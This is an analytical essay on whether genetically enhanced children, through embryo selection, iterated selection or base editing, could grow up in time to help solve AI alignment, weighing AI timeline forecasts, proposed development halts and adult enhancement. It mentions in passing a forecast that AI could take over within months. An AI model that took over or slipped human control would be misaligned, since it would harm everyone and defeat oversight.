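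The estimated effects come from genome-wide association studies, in which researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and look for variants that are more common in those with more of the trait. Most of the variants in a score probably have no effect themselves but lie close to an unknown variant that does, and people usually inherit the two together. Such variants are good enough for choosing among embryos, but they are a serious problem for editing, because changing a variant that has no effect would not change the trait.

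### The expected gain

If a couple has *n* embryos and picks the one with the highest score, the average gain over picking at random is approximately

gain in IQ points ≈ i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here i(n) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts through direct genetic effects, meaning the effects of a person's own genes rather than of the home their parents provide.

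The formula halves R² because siblings differ less than strangers do. Lello, Hsu and colleagues (2023) checked this on about 21,000 pairs of British siblings in *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping*. They found that the spread of scores for most traits was narrower between siblings than in the general population by close to the expected factor of √2. For scores predicting reasoning test performance, the spread was about 6 percent narrower still, probably because people tend to have children with partners who resemble them. Some of the researchers work for Genomic Prediction, which sells embryo tests, but this part of their paper confirms standard genetics.

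Choosing the embryo with the highest polygenic score out of ten, rather than one at random, gives an expected gain of about 9.4 IQ points if the score explains 33% of the variance in IQ (R² = 0.33), and about 5.2 points if it explains 10%. The gain is 1.54 × 15 × √(R²/2), where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is halved because genetic variance among siblings is about half that of the general population.

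| R² | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.14 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.33 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |

Extra embryos soon add little, because each new one is less likely than the last to beat the best so far. Having ten times as many embryos increases the gain by only about 60 percent.

These figures also assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but many embryos do not. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, models the losses from abnormal embryos, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage in two groups of real IVF patients. Selecting from ten embryos with the best score available in 2016 would in theory have gained about 3 points. With the losses and the patients' actual egg counts included, the modelled gain was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Better scores would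 raise these gains, but a typical patient starts with only about five embryos.

For a single family, even a gain of 5 points is hard to notice. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a child selected in this way would outscore an unselected brother or sister only about 63 percent of the time. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an article in the genetics newsletter The Infinitesimal, points out that one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. That is a fair warning to parents, but it matters less for a whole population, because random testing errors cancel out across many people and a shift in the average does not.

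A small rise in the average also has a disproportionate effect at the top. Raising a group's mean IQ from 100 to 105 nearly triples the share above 145, from about 0.13 percent to 0.38 percent. But among 10,000 selected children, this means about 38 people above 145 instead of 13. A 30-point rise would produce about 1,600. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) asked in their subtitle whether embryo selection was a "curiosity or game-changer". For making AI safe, choosing once from a handful of embryos looks much closer to a curiosity, unless millions of couples do it.

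### How accurate the scores are

R² is the only unsettled term in the formula. Gwern took 33 percent as the minimum that common genetic variants could explain, based on studies of whether unrelated people with more similar DNA also have more similar test results, and thought better tests might raise it above 44 percent. The Infinitesimal puts the ceiling at 14 percent, based on a large study of siblings. With ten embryos, 33 percent implies a gain of 9 IQ points, and 14 percent implies 6.

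The sibling figure is the right one here because embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home. Unrelated people with different DNA also tend to have different upbringings, so a score can predict their IQs partly by picking up those differences. That part of its accuracy doesn't help in choosing among a couple's embryos.

*Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (Selzam, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) measured how much less polygenic scores predict within families than between them. It used British fraternal twins, who share a home but are no more alike genetically than other siblings. According to the paper's discussion section, estimates for IQ and educational achievement were on average 60 percent smaller within families than between them. The abstract instead has the estimates between families as 60 percent greater, which would make those within families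 only 37.5 percent smaller. In the most relevant comparison, which used the polygenic score for IQ to predict IQ itself, the estimate was 48 percent smaller within families. Much of the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the parents' education and occupations.

In the same study, the differences between twins' scores explained 1.5 percent of the differences in their IQs. A twin whose score was one standard deviation higher had an IQ about 2 points higher. At that rate, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 2.3 points.

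Polygenic scores have improved since. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, combined a score for intelligence with one for years of schooling. The combined score explained 12 percent of the variation in cognitive ability at age 25, and 15 percent of the variation in a more stable measure that pooled tests taken from early childhood onwards. If all of this came from direct effects, the best of ten embryos would gain about 5.7 IQ points based on the first figure, or 6.3 based on the second. But the study compared unrelated people, and the slope (the number of IQ points that go with each extra unit of score) may be smaller between siblings. The gain shrinks in proportion to the slope, so if the slope is a quarter to a half smaller, 5.7 points becomes roughly 3 or 4.

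Companies' figures are higher. According to a reader's comment in the magazine Aporia, the online calculator of the embryo-testing company Herasight shows a gain of about 7 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, assuming the embryo implants. By the formula, a gain that large requires an R² of about 0.18 between siblings, which is more than Lin and Plomin found even between strangers and more than is possible according to The Infinitesimal. The company might have better data, or it might be predicting underlying ability rather than performance on one test, which makes the same genetic score look more accurate. Even if the company is right, its figure is only 1 to 4 points above the independent estimates, which changes little for the emergency argument.

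The 14 percent ceiling could rise, because it applies to scores built from common variants. Capalbo and colleagues note that these scores usually leave out rare variants and larger rearrangements of DNA. Twin studies attribute much more of the variation in IQ to genes than any score has captured, so there may well be more to find. But the scores work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the research subjects had European ancestry. The Infinitesimal also cites evidence that the scores predict IQ less well in richer families, who are the most likely customers.

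### Repeating the cycle

A single round of selection, even from a hundred embryos, could not reach Benson-Tilsen's target of 30 to 50 points. Iterated embryo selection would reach it by adding up many small gains. If a laboratory picked the best of ten embryos in each of several families, bred from those, and picked again, each round would add about 5.2 points at an R² of 0.10. At that rate, 30 points would take about six rounds and 50 points about ten. His more ambitious goal of seven standard deviations would take about twenty.

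Those counts are optimistic. Selection uses up the variation it depends on, because the favoured variants eventually become universal in the breeding group. Each round also reshuffles the chromosomes, which gradually separates the variants in the score from the unknown ones that affect intelligence, making the score less accurate. Starting with more donors would help with the first problem but would make the resulting child less closely related to any of them. Gwern notes that crossing the final embryos back with the original donors would restore the resemblance but undo most of the gain. For parents, the result might therefore be closer to adoption than to having a child of their own, which would probably limit demand.

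Laboratories can already fertilize human eggs, score the embryos and derive stem cells from them, but they cannot yet complete the cycle by reliably turning those stem cells into healthy eggs and sperm. Most of the progress Gwern described was in mice and rats. Researchers at the time spoke of enabling infertile and same-sex couples to have genetically related children this way within five or ten years, but clinics still do not offer it. Iterated selection would require more than those couples need, because the procedure would have to work many times in succession without harmful mutations or other faults building up. Researchers would then have to show that a person conceived after ten such rounds would be healthy.

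Stem-cell-derived eggs would be useful even without repeated rounds of selection, because a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos instead of five. Gwern thought this might bring gains of one or two standard deviations in practice. The formula gives lower estimates for 500 embryos, about 10 points at an R² of 0.10 and about 18 at Gwern's 0.33. Shulman and Bostrom were right to treat these gametes as the turning point, but most of the difference comes from repeating the selection.

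### Editing many places at once

In principle, a laboratory could edit an embryo's DNA at every place where a different variant would be better, and add rare variants that neither parent carries. The theoretical gains are at least as large as those from iterated selection and would not require several rounds of breeding.

Each genetic change has a very small effect. Lin and Plomin report that even the strongest common variants each account for less than 0.05 percent of the variation in cognitive ability. For a variant that half of all chromosomes carry, that is at most about half an IQ point per copy. Adding thirty points would therefore take more than sixty successful changes even if each had the largest known effect, and would realistically take hundreds.

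Researchers also mostly do not know which genetic variants to edit. A variant that only lies near a causal one can still help rank embryos, but editing it would not raise intelligence. Identifying the causal variants requires larger studies of more varied populations and laboratory work on individual variants. Embryo selection needs only correlations, which is the main reason it is already on sale.

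The experiments on human embryos in 2026 involved far fewer changes. Conventional CRISPR editing cuts both DNA strands, and early human embryos repair such cuts badly, sometimes losing a large piece of a chromosome or all of it. Base editing, which Zimmer (2026) traces to work by the Harvard geneticist David Liu and colleagues in 2016, nicks only one strand and changes one DNA letter into another. In 2025 doctors used it to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder. That baby was already ill and had much to gain, whereas an embryo edited for intelligence would probably have been healthy without the edits.

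In June 2026, a team at Columbia University reported using base editing on human embryos that it did not intend to implant (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*). The team targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and a pair of nearly identical genes for fetal haemoglobin. In one set of embryos, 61 percent of the cells had the intended PCSK9 change in both copies of the gene, 23 percent had it in one copy, and 16 percent were unchanged. The team checked 117 cells for damage to the two targeted chromosomes and found none. Some embryos developed normally for almost a week when the team injected the editor as a finished protein. When it injected RNA instructions for making the protein instead, all 19 embryos stopped growing within days.

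This is progress on the worst problem with earlier editing, but it is still far from making sixty changes. Seven of the nine embryos the team could assess were mosaics, with the edit in some cells but not others. Mosaicism also makes testing less reliable, because clinics sample cells from the embryo's outer layer, which may differ from the cells that form the fetus. Jerabek and colleagues suggest editing within about 5 to 12 hours of fertilization, before the embryo first copies its DNA, but they consider clinical use premature.

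A laboratory could avoid the problem by editing stem cells, reading their DNA, and discarding any with errors. The Columbia team produced three stem-cell lines from its edited embryos, checked one for stray haemoglobin edits, and found none. But making a child from such a line would require eggs or sperm made from stem cells, a step that is also missing for iterated selection.

A team led by the University of Cambridge also published a study in June 2026, which used base editing purely for research. The team switched off the gene NANOG and found that embryos without it could not form the cells that become the body. The embryos developed for no more than six and a half days. One expert told the Science Media Centre that the study showed base editing's potential as a research tool but did not show that editing embryos was safe for patients.

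### Who is trying to edit embryos

The embryo-editing startup Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and Undark (2026) reports that its co-founder Cathy Tie blamed "co-founder conflict". She launched Origin Genomics in New York the same month. The new company says it aims to prevent severe inherited diseases with well-understood causes. It describes itself as focused solely on research, and lists mosaicism and unintended edits among the problems it is working on. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported in September that Origin was testing its technology in cells.

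Tie has not ruled out enhancement permanently. In an interview excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint*, she paused when asked whether she would always oppose it, then said that "right now, the technology is not ready for that". Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* describes scientists' concern that the United States is becoming more accepting of editing for enhancement. Their concern is reasonable, since the same tools would serve both correction and enhancement. But a company would not learn which hundreds of variants to change for intelligence by correcting one well-understood mutation.

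### What could go wrong

Ordinary embryo selection adds no physical risk beyond those of IVF and the biopsy, because the couple could have had the same child by chance. Editing does add risk, because it can change DNA in unintended places. In the Columbia experiments, the haemoglobin edit also changed DNA at 11 of 14 other places that the team had reason to suspect. At the worst of these, about 37 percent of the DNA the team read had changed. The PCSK9 edit was much cleaner, changing only one of more than 120 candidate unintended sites, and that one in less than 1 percent of cases. Choosing targets carefully therefore makes a large difference, but someone who needs a hundred particular edits cannot always pick clean ones. Even if each edit had a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm, sixty edits together would have a 45 percent chance.

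Even perfectly accurate editing or embryo selection can do harm if the genes involved affect more than one trait. Gwern holds that variants linked to higher intelligence are consistently linked to less disease. The Infinitesimal disagrees, citing genetic correlations between IQ and autism (0.21) and between years of schooling and bipolar disorder (0.28). It calculates that picking the best of ten embryos for schooling would multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4. The link with schooling is also relevant to selection for IQ, because Lin and Plomin's score gets much of its predictive power from schooling data.

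If the usual risk of bipolar disorder is 1 percent, one round of such selection raises it to 1.4 percent, which some parents would accept. Ten rounds would raise it to about 17 percent if the correlation stayed the same. A laboratory could counter this by also selecting against bipolar disorder, though this would somewhat reduce the gain in intelligence. Gwern favours selecting on many traits at once for this sort of reason, but a laboratory can do this only for traits that researchers have measured in very large numbers of people. IQ is also genetically correlated with lower conscientiousness (−0.25) and slightly lower agreeableness (−0.10), which is awkward for a plan that relies on enhanced people being careful and cooperative.

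The scores may also be unreliable for predicting the largest gains, which lie far outside the range of the people on whom researchers built them. Lin and Plomin found a linear relationship between score and ability across their whole sample, but only 19 of their participants had scores more than three standard deviations above average, and in middle childhood those participants had IQs of about 110. At an R² of 0.10, a predicted gain of 50 points requires a score more than ten standard deviations above average, which no one has ever had. The relationship might stay linear that far out, or it might not, because variants that each help slightly interfere with one another or because brains have limits that ordinary variation never reaches. Lello and colleagues acknowledge that their own disease scores could miss effects of this kind even within the normal range, because there is little data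 at the extremes.

Animal experiments can catch some gross failures but not this one, because mice have no equivalent of an IQ score. Mice can mislead even about basic development. The Cambridge team found that NANOG works differently in human embryos than in mouse embryos. A cautious programme could start with gains of 5 or 10 points and study those people before attempting larger gains. But each step would take decades to assess properly, because Lin and Plomin's score predicted almost nothing about children aged two to four and was most accurate at 25.

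## Whether enhanced people could arrive in time

For any method of enhancing embryos, the emergency argument depends on the babies growing up to become researchers. Scientists first have to make the method usable. Parents then have to conceive and raise the children, who have to master a difficult subject and discover something in it. Money can speed up the laboratory work, but it can do very little to speed up the other steps.

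### From conception to a first discovery

Clinics already sell embryo selection, so the only delay with that method is the time a child takes to grow up and train. A child conceived in early 2027 would turn 22, the usual age for finishing a first degree, in late 2049. After a doctorate, they would begin independent research in the mid-2050s. But one round of selection adds only a few IQ points, too few to matter much for alignment.

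The larger gains depend on techniques that nobody has yet made work in humans. If these techniques become available in 2035 and the first child is born in 2036, that child will turn 25 in 2061. The 2035 date is an assumption, and perhaps an optimistic one, because stem-cell-derived gametes have seemed five or ten years away for a long time.

| | Selected embryo, conceived early 2027 | Stronger method, ready in 2035 |
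|---|---|---|
| Birth | late 2027 | 2036 |
| Age 22 | late 2049 | 2058 |
| Age 25 | late 2052 | 2061 |
| Age 30 | late 2057 | 2066 |
| Age 40 | late 2067 | 2076 |

Which row matters depends on when people do their most important work. The economist Benjamin Jones found in *Age and Great Invention* (2010) that Nobel laureates and notable inventors mostly made their great achievements in their thirties and forties. Some people do so earlier, as Einstein did with special relativity at 26 and Alan Turing did with his paper on computable numbers at 24. The typical age in Jones's study rose by about six years over the twentieth century, largely because newcomers needed longer to learn what was already known. Alignment is a young field with less to learn than physics, so its researchers may start contributing earlier. By the 2050s, though, newcomers will have to understand decades of failed ideas.

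Extremely able children can also move through education faster. Terence Tao had a doctorate by age 21. Moving faster might save an enhanced child about five years, but not fifteen.

The table also follows only the first child, not a cohort. Regulators and parents might reasonably want to see healthy ten-year-olds before thousands of couples used a new method. In that case most of the cohort would be born after 2046 and would turn 25 after 2071. Benson-Tilsen is not much more optimistic. His *FAQ* allows at least 15 or 20 years for the children to grow up, and its worked examples compare saving the world 40 years from now (roughly 2066) with saving it 50 years from now (roughly 2076).

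### What the forecasts measure

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will more likely than not arrive in 2027. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If they are right, the child conceived in early 2027 will be a newborn, or not yet born, when these systems appear.

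Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast from the project's own model had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up at less than 4 percent. The team then tried several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The forecast could move back again, since it moved this far on one main piece of evidence, and several of the extrapolations use data about a single company. But it would have to be wrong by a very large margin for enhanced children to grow up before the superhuman researcher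 arrives.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, gives a much later date. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance of 2065 or earlier. The median for superforecasters, people with very good forecasting records, was 2047.

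Those years assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does puts the experts' overall estimate at roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent (rather than 50) by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. On these figures, the child conceived in 2027 has about a 60 percent chance of turning 22 before AGI arrives, and the child born in 2036 has about a 40 percent chance of turning 29 before it does.

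The two forecasts differ because the groups disagree about how fast AI is improving, not because their definitions differ. The institute set a lower standard of ability than Lifland and colleagues did, since outperforming a 90th-percentile professional is easier than outperforming the best expert, yet its panel expects AI to meet it much later. The limit on cost and the need for panelists to agree would add some delay, but hardly two decades.

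Recent experience favours the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. The institute's panel also answered before METR's estimate came out, and others have since revised their views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months. Being wrong about 18 months does not prove that someone is wrong about 2050, and many sceptics remain, but the 2050 median is more likely to move closer than further away.

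A catastrophe could come years after any of these milestones, or never. The deadline for enhancement is the last date on which better human thinking could still change the outcome. Researchers would have to find a reliable alignment method, persuade others that it worked and build it into a system before that system became too powerful to correct. Someone who turns 22 in late 2049 would therefore be too late to help with an AI that became dangerous in 2050.

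### Urgency and delay

The sooner dangerous AI arrives, the stronger the claim that there is an emergency, but the less time people enhanced as embryos have to grow up and help. If Lifland and colleagues are right, there is good reason for alarm, but these people will be toddlers in 2030 and are very unlikely to be able to help. They might be old enough to help if AGI arrives in 2065, but it is harder to persuade others that a danger 40 years away should override ordinary objections to enhancement.

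This is a tension rather than a contradiction, because a distant danger can make a slow remedy urgent. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2065, and deflecting it took 35 years, people would have to start almost at once. But the example is compelling only because it assumes that nothing faster would work. With AI, the same decades could also be used for everything else that might help, including alignment research by unenhanced people, political agreements and ways of enhancing adults.

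Benson-Tilsen responds by questioning the short forecasts. He considers it overconfident to put more than an 80 percent chance on dangerous AI within 15 years. In the *FAQ*, he argues that current systems got most of their abilities by imitating skills that humans had already recorded, so their rapid improvement is weak evidence that they can develop new skills for themselves. They need far more examples than a person does, and he thinks they remain worse at forming new concepts. He also expects AI to speed up the most important research only slightly, because coding time was never its bottleneck.

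METR's estimate counts against Benson-Tilsen's last point because it concerns how quickly AI is improving, not how quickly programmers work. He could answer that companies may be making faster progress on an approach that won't lead to general intelligence. Nobody can rule that out, but it is an increasingly uncomfortable assumption as AI takes over more of the research.

One commenter on the *FAQ* proposed a possibility between the two. AI systems of the early 2030s might learn to build their own successors but pick up really new skills slowly, because each improvement would require training a new model. They could stay that way for many years, and humans might be faster at finding the next breakthrough. Benson-Tilsen called this a "weird middle ground" but found parts of it plausible. Enhanced people could then still contribute after AI had passed several of the forecasters' milestones,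 if the slow period lasted until they were adults.

### A halt long enough to grow up in

The main reply to the concern that enhanced people might arrive too late is to halt AI development while they grow up. Benson-Tilsen argues that a halt needs a plan for ending it safely, which enhancement would provide. He compares a halt without such a plan to bailing water out of a leaking boat without repairing the hull.

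MIRI's researchers have drafted an agreement that might provide enough time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some well-known models had already used by 2025, and would monitor those above 10²². It would track specialized AI chips and require any group of more than 16 leading chips to be in a monitored facility. It would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer. The halt would last until researchers had dealt with the dangers, which could take decades.

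The draft says that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that partial versions would gain little time. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the two countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Even the longer delay would end before a child born at its start was old enough for school.

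Most other proposed delays are also far too short. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The child conceived in 2027 would be 12 in late 2039. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a wait could give outsiders time to test the model, but even ten 90-day waits would add up to only about two and a half years, roughly a tenth of the time it takes to grow up.

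A halt would also have to last long enough for enhanced people to grow up. Suppose that an agreement has an 8 percent chance of collapsing each year. It then has about a 66 percent chance of lasting 5 years, a 12 percent chance of lasting 25, and a 5 percent chance of lasting the roughly 35 years until an enhanced child born in 2036 turns 25. For even odds of lasting 35 years, the annual risk of collapse could be no more than about 2 percent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, but several countries have acquired nuclear weapons outside it, and a single failure to prevent superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

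Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes up the neglected question of how a halt would end. Finke examined major treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly provide for a country that wants to leave early. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new international body would work out the conditions for safely resuming development. A country could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far took about that long, so the remaining members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

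This is a sensible design for getting suspicious governments to sign, but it gives weak protection to a project that takes 25 or 35 years. Companies that expected the restrictions to expire would spend the final years preparing to race. A panel of experts might declare alignment solved before the enhanced cohort was old enough to check, and the case for enhancement depends on today's experts being unable to judge this reliably. Removing the option to leave would not necessarily help, because governments might then refuse to join or secretly break the agreement.

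Finke points out that limits on computing also become less effective over time, because better algorithms and data can improve AI without larger training runs. If better methods halved the computing needed for a dangerous system every two years, the requirement would fall to about one four-thousandth of its original level after 24 years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. Governments would have to enforce both restrictions for a generation, even though research is much easier to hide than a data centre.

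A long halt would also have drawbacks, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years. Waiting can be worthwhile if it makes the launch safer, but the best delay is less than ten years in most of the cases he models.

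With Bostrom's constant 1-in-40 risk of dying each year, about 54 percent of people alive today would survive a 25-year wait for an enhanced cohort. If the cohort then reduced the risk of catastrophe to 20 percent, the risk of launching now would have to exceed about 56 percent for the wait to increase the average life expectancy of people alive today. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is far higher, so they can accept Bostrom's assumptions and still favour waiting. Someone who puts it at 10 or 25 percent could favour waiting only by also giving weight to future generations, which Bostrom deliberately leaves out. Many people who worry about extinction do give them weight, and this makes a much longer halt reasonable.

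Benson-Tilsen points out that if enhancement is the only lasting solution, completing it a year earlier is worth as much as extending the halt by a year. He uses this to argue for speeding up enhancement, but it also means that if careful testing of an embryo technique takes an extra five years, extending the halt by five years makes up for the delay.

### Enhancing adults

If the time children take to grow up is the problem, enhancing adults seems better. Adult enhancement might use gene therapy in the brain, drugs, transplanted cells or brain–computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a web page on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site for potential researchers and funders, has a reading list that includes work on both embryos and adults.

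If an enhanced adult needs two years to develop new ways of thinking, an adult method ready in 2059 would produce a mature researcher in 2061, the same year as an embryo method ready in 2035. An adult method could therefore take 24 years longer to develop and still produce mature researchers as early. Adult enhancement could also begin with experienced alignment researchers who have already shown good judgement, whereas nobody can tell whether an embryo will have good judgement or any interest in AI.

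Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning, but he has doubts about adult research beyond slow experiments and less flexible brains. An experiment might yield only one data point. Intelligence tests become less informative when people take them repeatedly, and animals are of little use for testing whether a treatment raises human intelligence. The skull and the blood–brain barrier, which keeps many substances in the blood from reaching the brain, make it hard to deliver a treatment to enough cells. A developing brain can also compensate for a small genetic change in ways that an adult brain may not. He expects the work to take decades without a huge investment, though he says he could easily be wrong.

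These are good reasons to think that an adult method is less likely to work, but not that it would be slower, since the embryo method also takes decades. Which is the better bet depends on how soon dangerous AI is likely to arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that research on adults has a 10 percent chance of producing enhanced people who can help by 2042, that research on embryos has a 60 percent chance of doing so by 2061, and that neither is any use once dangerous AI exists. If dangerous AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, given that it has not already arrived, the chance that enhanced people come in time is about 10 percent with embryos and 4 percent with adults. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, the figures are about 1.5 percent with embryos and 1.9 percent with adults. The people most worried that AI will soon be dangerous therefore have the most reason to fund research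 on adults, even if it will probably fail.

### Using AI to speed up the biology

AI might also make the enhancement methods available sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, predicts that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in a decade, even if AI did not rapidly improve itself. A reliable way to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, or a complete list of the genetic variants that affect intelligence, could be among the early results.

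This would shorten only the laboratory stage. If AI made the stronger methods ready in 2028 instead of 2035, the first child would be born in 2029 and turn 25 in 2054, seven years earlier than otherwise. Speeding up the biology further could not save much more time, because the child would still take just as long to grow up. AI tutors might help a gifted teenager learn faster, but they cannot turn a five-year-old into a researcher. AI also cannot quickly establish that a person conceived by a new technique is healthy at 20.

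AI able to replace scientists across biology might also be close to the kind that the plan is meant to prevent. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that narrow AI can help with biomedical research without anyone building a smarter-than-human general system. The reply is therefore consistent with a halt that still allows specialized tools, though these would probably bring smaller gains.

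If AI is about to transform biology, that strengthens the case for enhancing adults more than the case for enhancing embryos. Childhood and education take up most of the embryo timeline, so AI could shorten only the first few years. The timeline for adult enhancement is almost entirely research. Some experiments would still take months, but AI could design better ones and help scientists run many at once.

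### Insurance against slow AI progress

The remaining reply is that dangerous AI may take much longer to arrive than people fear, and that it would be foolish not to prepare for that possibility. Benson-Tilsen adds that if AI arrives within five years and alignment is hard, very little anyone does now will help, so it is better to prepare for futures in which effort can make a difference. He regrets not starting work on enhancement ten years ago.

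He reasons that an intervention that saves the world in 40 years rather than 50 prevents the catastrophes that would have happened in between. If dangerous AI has a steady 5 percent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not yet arrived is about 13 percent after 40 years and 8 percent after 50, so intervening earlier reduces the risk by about 5 percentage points. With a 10 percent yearly chance, the reduction is about 1 point. Writing as tsvibt (2022), he had earlier suggested a similar rule of thumb in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, that bringing a successful plan forward by *n* years reduces the risk by roughly *n*/3 to *n*/2 percentage points.

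The result still largely holds if dangerous AI is likely to arrive soon, as long as there is some chance that it takes several decades. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that dangerous AI will arrive within ten years and, if it has not, gives it a 3 percent chance of arriving each year after that. Moving the solution from year 50 to year 40 still reduces the risk by about 1 percentage point.

The assumption that the plan works matters much more. The calculation treats disaster as certain if AI arrives without the plan, and rescue as certain if the plan is completed. If the chance of disaster is instead one in three, and an enhanced cohort has a 1-in-10 chance of preventing it, the 5 points shrink to about a sixth of a point and the 1 point to about a thirtieth. Even those numbers could justify a modest research budget, because few people work on enhancement and the stakes are very high,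 but they fall far short of supporting the claim that enhanced children are humanity's best hope.

Even as insurance, the plan comes with pressure to hurry. With the 5 percent yearly chance, postponing the solution from year 35 to year 40 reduces the plan's benefit by nearly 4 percentage points if it is certain to work, and by more than a tenth of a point after the same corrections. A developer who spent five more years checking the health of animals and the first few children would reduce the benefit by that much.

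## What an emergency must be like to suspend ordinary moral rules

When a delay seems to put everyone's life at risk, some people will want to skip safety checks. Philosophers, courts and public-health officials have faced similar pressure over bombing, trespass and quarantine, and each has worked out conditions under which an emergency permits something normally wrong.

These conditions matter only when an action would break an ordinary moral rule. A couple who buy a polygenic score where it is legal do not need an emergency to excuse them. People would need that excuse to edit embryos before anyone knew it was safe, to edit them despite a ban, or to pressure parents to take part.

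### Supreme emergency

The political theorist Michael Walzer gave the best-known account in his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*. He thought Britain was right to bomb German cities in the early years of the Second World War, when a Nazi victory looked likely, even though he considered it gravely immoral to aim at killing civilians. Borrowing a phrase from Churchill, he called such a situation a supreme emergency. The danger must be imminent, and it must be far worse than an ordinary military defeat, as the massacre or enslavement of a people would be. Walzer does not say when Britain's emergency ended, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* infers that it ended around the end of 1941, by which time Britain had the Soviet Union and the United States as allies. Walzer condemns the later raids as simply immoral.

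Even the early raids may not pass his tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands* points out that a German invasion became unlikely once British fighter pilots had won the Battle of Britain in 1940. The raids were also very inaccurate, so they may have done little about whatever danger Britain still faced. A British government inquiry, the Butt Report, found in August 1941 that only about a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

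Human extinction passes the test of gravity more easily than anything Britain faced. Walzer describes the end of a community's way of life as the greatest loss imaginable "except for the destruction of humanity itself". But the usual definition of existential risk also includes harder cases, in which people survive with much worse prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Walzer for treating the death of a community's members and the loss of their way of life as the same thing, since conquered peoples have often adapted and sometimes flourished. The same criticism applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's concern that people may not keep pace with AI economically. Falling behind could be a terrible loss, but it would not permit everything that a threat to kill everyone might.

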